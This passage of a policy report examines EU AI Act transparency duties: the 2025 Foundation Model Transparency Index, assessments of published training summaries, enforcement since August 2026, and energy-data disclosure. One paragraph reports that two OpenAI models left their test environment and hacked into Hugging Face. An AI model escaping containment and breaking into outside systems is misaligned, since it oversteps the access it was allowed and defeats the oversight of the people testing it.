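Content marking is better suited to testing than model documentation is. An engineer can crop, compress and re-save a marked image a thousand times and count how often a detector still finds the mark. The drafters must then decide whether the test resembles what people do, a question the tobacco committee failed to resolve. A mark that survives compression may not survive a screenshot, and a provider that knows the tests in advance can build a mark to pass them.

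## What providers disclose in practice

Companies give a completed Model Documentation Form to the AI Office on request and a shorter version to business customers, so outsiders do not see how they fill in the fields. Their answers still affect what the duty means. If most companies describe how they cleaned their training data in two vague sentences and no authority objects, others will treat that as enough. Researchers have measured what companies publish. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to penalise inadequate documentation.

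### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have graded AI companies on openness since 2023. They use "foundation model" for roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), they approached 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators.

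A company earns a point for each indicator by publishing a specific piece of information. For example, it has to name its five main sources for each way it obtained training data, such as licensing it or collecting it from its users. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, including data, computing power and energy. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after release, such as rules on use and effects on the economy.

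Seven companies wrote reports on their own leading models. The Index team compiled reports on the other six companies, using AI agents to search for information and checking each finding by hand.

| Companies | Average score | Who compiled the reports |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 | The companies |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek | 36 | The first four companies themselves, the Index team for the others |
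| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 | The Index team |

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' economic effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from the model having seen the questions in training.

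The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were far more open than the rest. On average, they earned about five times as many points for disclosing what goes into a model, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* on the website of Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts it. One explanation is that business customers ask for this information and can buy elsewhere. Another is that these companies have less to hide about their data.

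The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but these figures and the 2025 average are not strictly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and that several low-scoring companies were new to the index that year. Much of the earlier rise came from a change of method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), companies published new information on an average of 16 indicators each.

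Changes at individual companies are better evidence. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6 points, which the new indicators could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to publish.

The Index reflects its authors' idea of transparency, which counts only public information, whereas under Article 53 most of the information goes to authorities and customers. A company could therefore score 14 even if it sent the AI Office perfect documentation, and IBM's score of 95 does not prove that IBM complies with the Act. The indicators also carry equal weight, so describing rewards for people who find flaws in its AI raises a company's score as much as naming the main sources of its licensed data.

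The Index is also not independent of the rules it helps to assess. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead researchers, is one of the two experts named on the Code's Transparency chapter. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition contributed to the Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. The Code's form and the Index therefore cover similar subjects partly because some of the same people worked on them. Kevin Klyman, another lead researcher, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

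### Published training summaries

The summary of training content is the only document under Article 53 that outsiders can check directly against an official template, but few have tried. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no earlier study of these summaries, so they developed their own method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

A search for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI found none. At the time, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a Brussels news site, that they were still working out what the rules required. Models launched before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027, but many large providers had released new models since then. Summaries for those newer models were probably overdue, although the AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

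By 20 January 2026 the researchers had found four summaries, all from smaller or open developers. They also assessed a "data summary" Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model, because the summary's structure resembled the template.

The team used 242 questions, such as whether the provider had named itself and whether it had listed its public datasets. One evaluator scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave more weight to the questions the team considered important. The "transparency" score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The "usefulness" score combines how easily readers can obtain the information and how easily they can understand it.

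| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant information |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Sends readers to other documents for its public data sources |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | A missing field on synthetic data, and a web page that is hard to save |
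| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Missing sections and answers that do not fit the questions |

When asked in the document whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data. Microsoft did not call the document a summary under the Act, and it released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it may not have to publish one yet. But a rights holder who found the file would probably take it for the official summary.

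The four good results are probably weak evidence about the large providers. Developers that publish a summary before anyone can penalize them for not publishing one are likely to be proud of their data. Bria trained its model only on licensed material, for which the template requires little detail, so its summary was easier to complete than that of a company that had crawled millions of websites.

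The scores also depend on what each provider chose to write, because evaluators cannot inspect the training data. A provider that left out a whole source would lose points for correctness only if something else in the document revealed the omission. A second person checked each assessment and recorded no disagreement, but having two people score separately would have been a stronger test. The researchers treated optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that volunteered more, so a summary that fully complies with the law can still lose points.

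Blankvoort and colleagues found faults in the template too. It relies heavily on free text, so providers answered the same field in different ways. They struggled to work out what an ideal answer would contain, because the AI Office had finished the template in private and they did not know why it had included some fields and left out others.

The researchers sent their findings to the four developers and asked to discuss them. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing, and it planned to take the criticism into account in its next summary. Here, academics with no official role influenced one provider's view of what a good summary is, while the AI Office had not yet publicly assessed any summary. The researchers recommend Apertus as a model for others, and officials may compare thin summaries with early examples like this.

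### Signatories and other companies

Signing the Code made no visible difference to whether providers had published training summaries by January 2026. Researchers looked for summaries from six large providers and found none. Four of the six had signed the full Code, while Meta and xAI had not. The lack of difference is unsurprising, because the template is mandatory for all of them.

In the 2025 Index, signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about how customers may use their models. The Code is unlikely to have caused this difference. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the scored products, which include Llama 4, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, all on the market before the final Code appeared in July 2025. Scoring finished before October, which left companies little time to change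 their practices. The Code's Transparency chapter also requires signatories to publish almost nothing.

Transparent companies may also be more likely to sign, since a company that already publishes its usage policy and keeps good records gives up little by signing. Signatories may differ from other companies in other ways that affect their scores, such as whether they sell to businesses or whether they wrote a report for the Index. Thirteen companies are too few to separate these effects, and one unusual company can create a gap. IBM, for example, scored 59 points above the average of the middle group, enough to raise the mean of a group of seven by about eight points.

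A better study would follow the same companies over several years and compare how much signatories and non-signatories of the Code changed after August 2026, when fines became possible. It would still not cover private documentation, where the Code should have its greatest effect.

The separate code on marking AI-generated content would be easier to study. More than 180 organisations had signed it by mid-August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses Content Credentials, which record a file's origin, and a hidden watermark called SynthID. A researcher could generate a thousand images with signatories' tools and a thousand with other companies' tools, then count how many in each group carry a detectable mark. This comparison would not show whether the code caused any difference.

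### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from model providers, test their models, order changes and restrict a model's availability. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

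The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests suggest that the AI Office now expects companies to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

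*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests covering safety, security and copyright. Since 21 companies had signed the whole Code, at least ten recipients had not. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that one set of requests dealt with copyright and transparency and particularly targeted companies that had neither joined the AI Office's voluntary talks nor published a training summary.

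If the Spanish account is correct, the AI Office has started with the breach that is easiest to prove. Officials can establish that a company has published nothing without deciding what the Act means by a "sufficiently detailed" summary. They will have to decide that when they receive a document like Microsoft's, which has the right headings but very little under some of them.

The AI Office does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December 2026. Four months is short for such a case. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under the draft procedural rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the AI Office can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. An official ruling on how much detail is enough could therefore be years away.

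Until then, the questions in the requests are probably the best guide to what officials expect. Lawyers who represent several providers can compare the questions. Rights holders and downstream companies, which receive no requests, have to rely on what the lawyers choose to publish.

The European Commission has also published guidance on parts of the Code, including *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which explains how to interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It draws on legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar report on the Transparency chapter could show what a useful 300-word description of data cleaning contains, and would clarify the requirements for most providers more than a fine against one of them would.

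Yicai reports that downstream companies can now complain to the AI Office when they think a model provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity falls short. The AI Office also accepts complaints from the public and confidential reports from people who work with providers. A decision on a downstream complaint could give the first official answer to how much information a customer needs for a "good understanding" of a model. But a small company may hesitate to report the supplier its product depends on.

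Documentation duties do not cover everything that officials need to know. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Code's documentation form would not have alerted the EU, because it has no field for test results. Serious incidents fall under separate rules for models with systemic risk.

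### Energy data as a test

The Ombudsman's inquiry on energy data was about the Code's form sometimes accepting "N/A" instead of a figure. Bertuzzi reports that Lagodinsky, who brought the complaint, also argued that this exemption makes the disclosure duty unenforceable. To challenge an "N/A", an official would first have to show that the provider had enough information to make an estimate.

Anjinho asked the Commission to answer these concerns and explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU. *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, supports Lagodinsky's reading, since it mentions no exemption for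 providers that do not know a model's consumption.

Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. In the announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she encouraged the Commission to act, but this is not binding.

Even closing the exemption would not give the public any energy figures. The energy data on the form goes to the AI Office and national authorities, and neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to pass it on to the public. Officials could publish industry-wide totals, but these would not show which models used the most energy.

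Providers have sometimes disclosed more voluntarily. In 2024 AI21 Labs told the Index team that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours and caused between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The upper energy figure is a third higher than the lower, but the upper emissions figure is 150 times the lower, presumably because emissions depend on how the electricity was generated. The final form does not ask for the sources of electricity, so the AI Office could be unable to narrow the range of emissions even when a provider has completed the form. In 2025 AI21 Labs did not publish these figures, even though its overall score had improved greatly since 2023.

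Outsiders could try to estimate a model's consumption from that of the data centre where it was trained, but those figures are also hard to get. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a complaint by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that EU rules keep the consumption of individual data centres secret. The complaint relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information.

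A journalist could also ask the Commission for the completed forms under the EU's rules on access to documents. A dispute under another EU law suggests how the Commission might respond. In September 2024 someone complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had refused access to a risk report by the social media platform X on its compliance with EU digital rules. The Commission argued that it could presume such reports to be confidential. The Ombudsman disagreed and found maladministration, but the Commission did not follow her recommendation to assess whether it could release the report, and she closed the case in February 2026. A request for a single energy figure might be more likely to succeed, because a total in kilowatt-hours reveals less about a company's methods than a risk report does.
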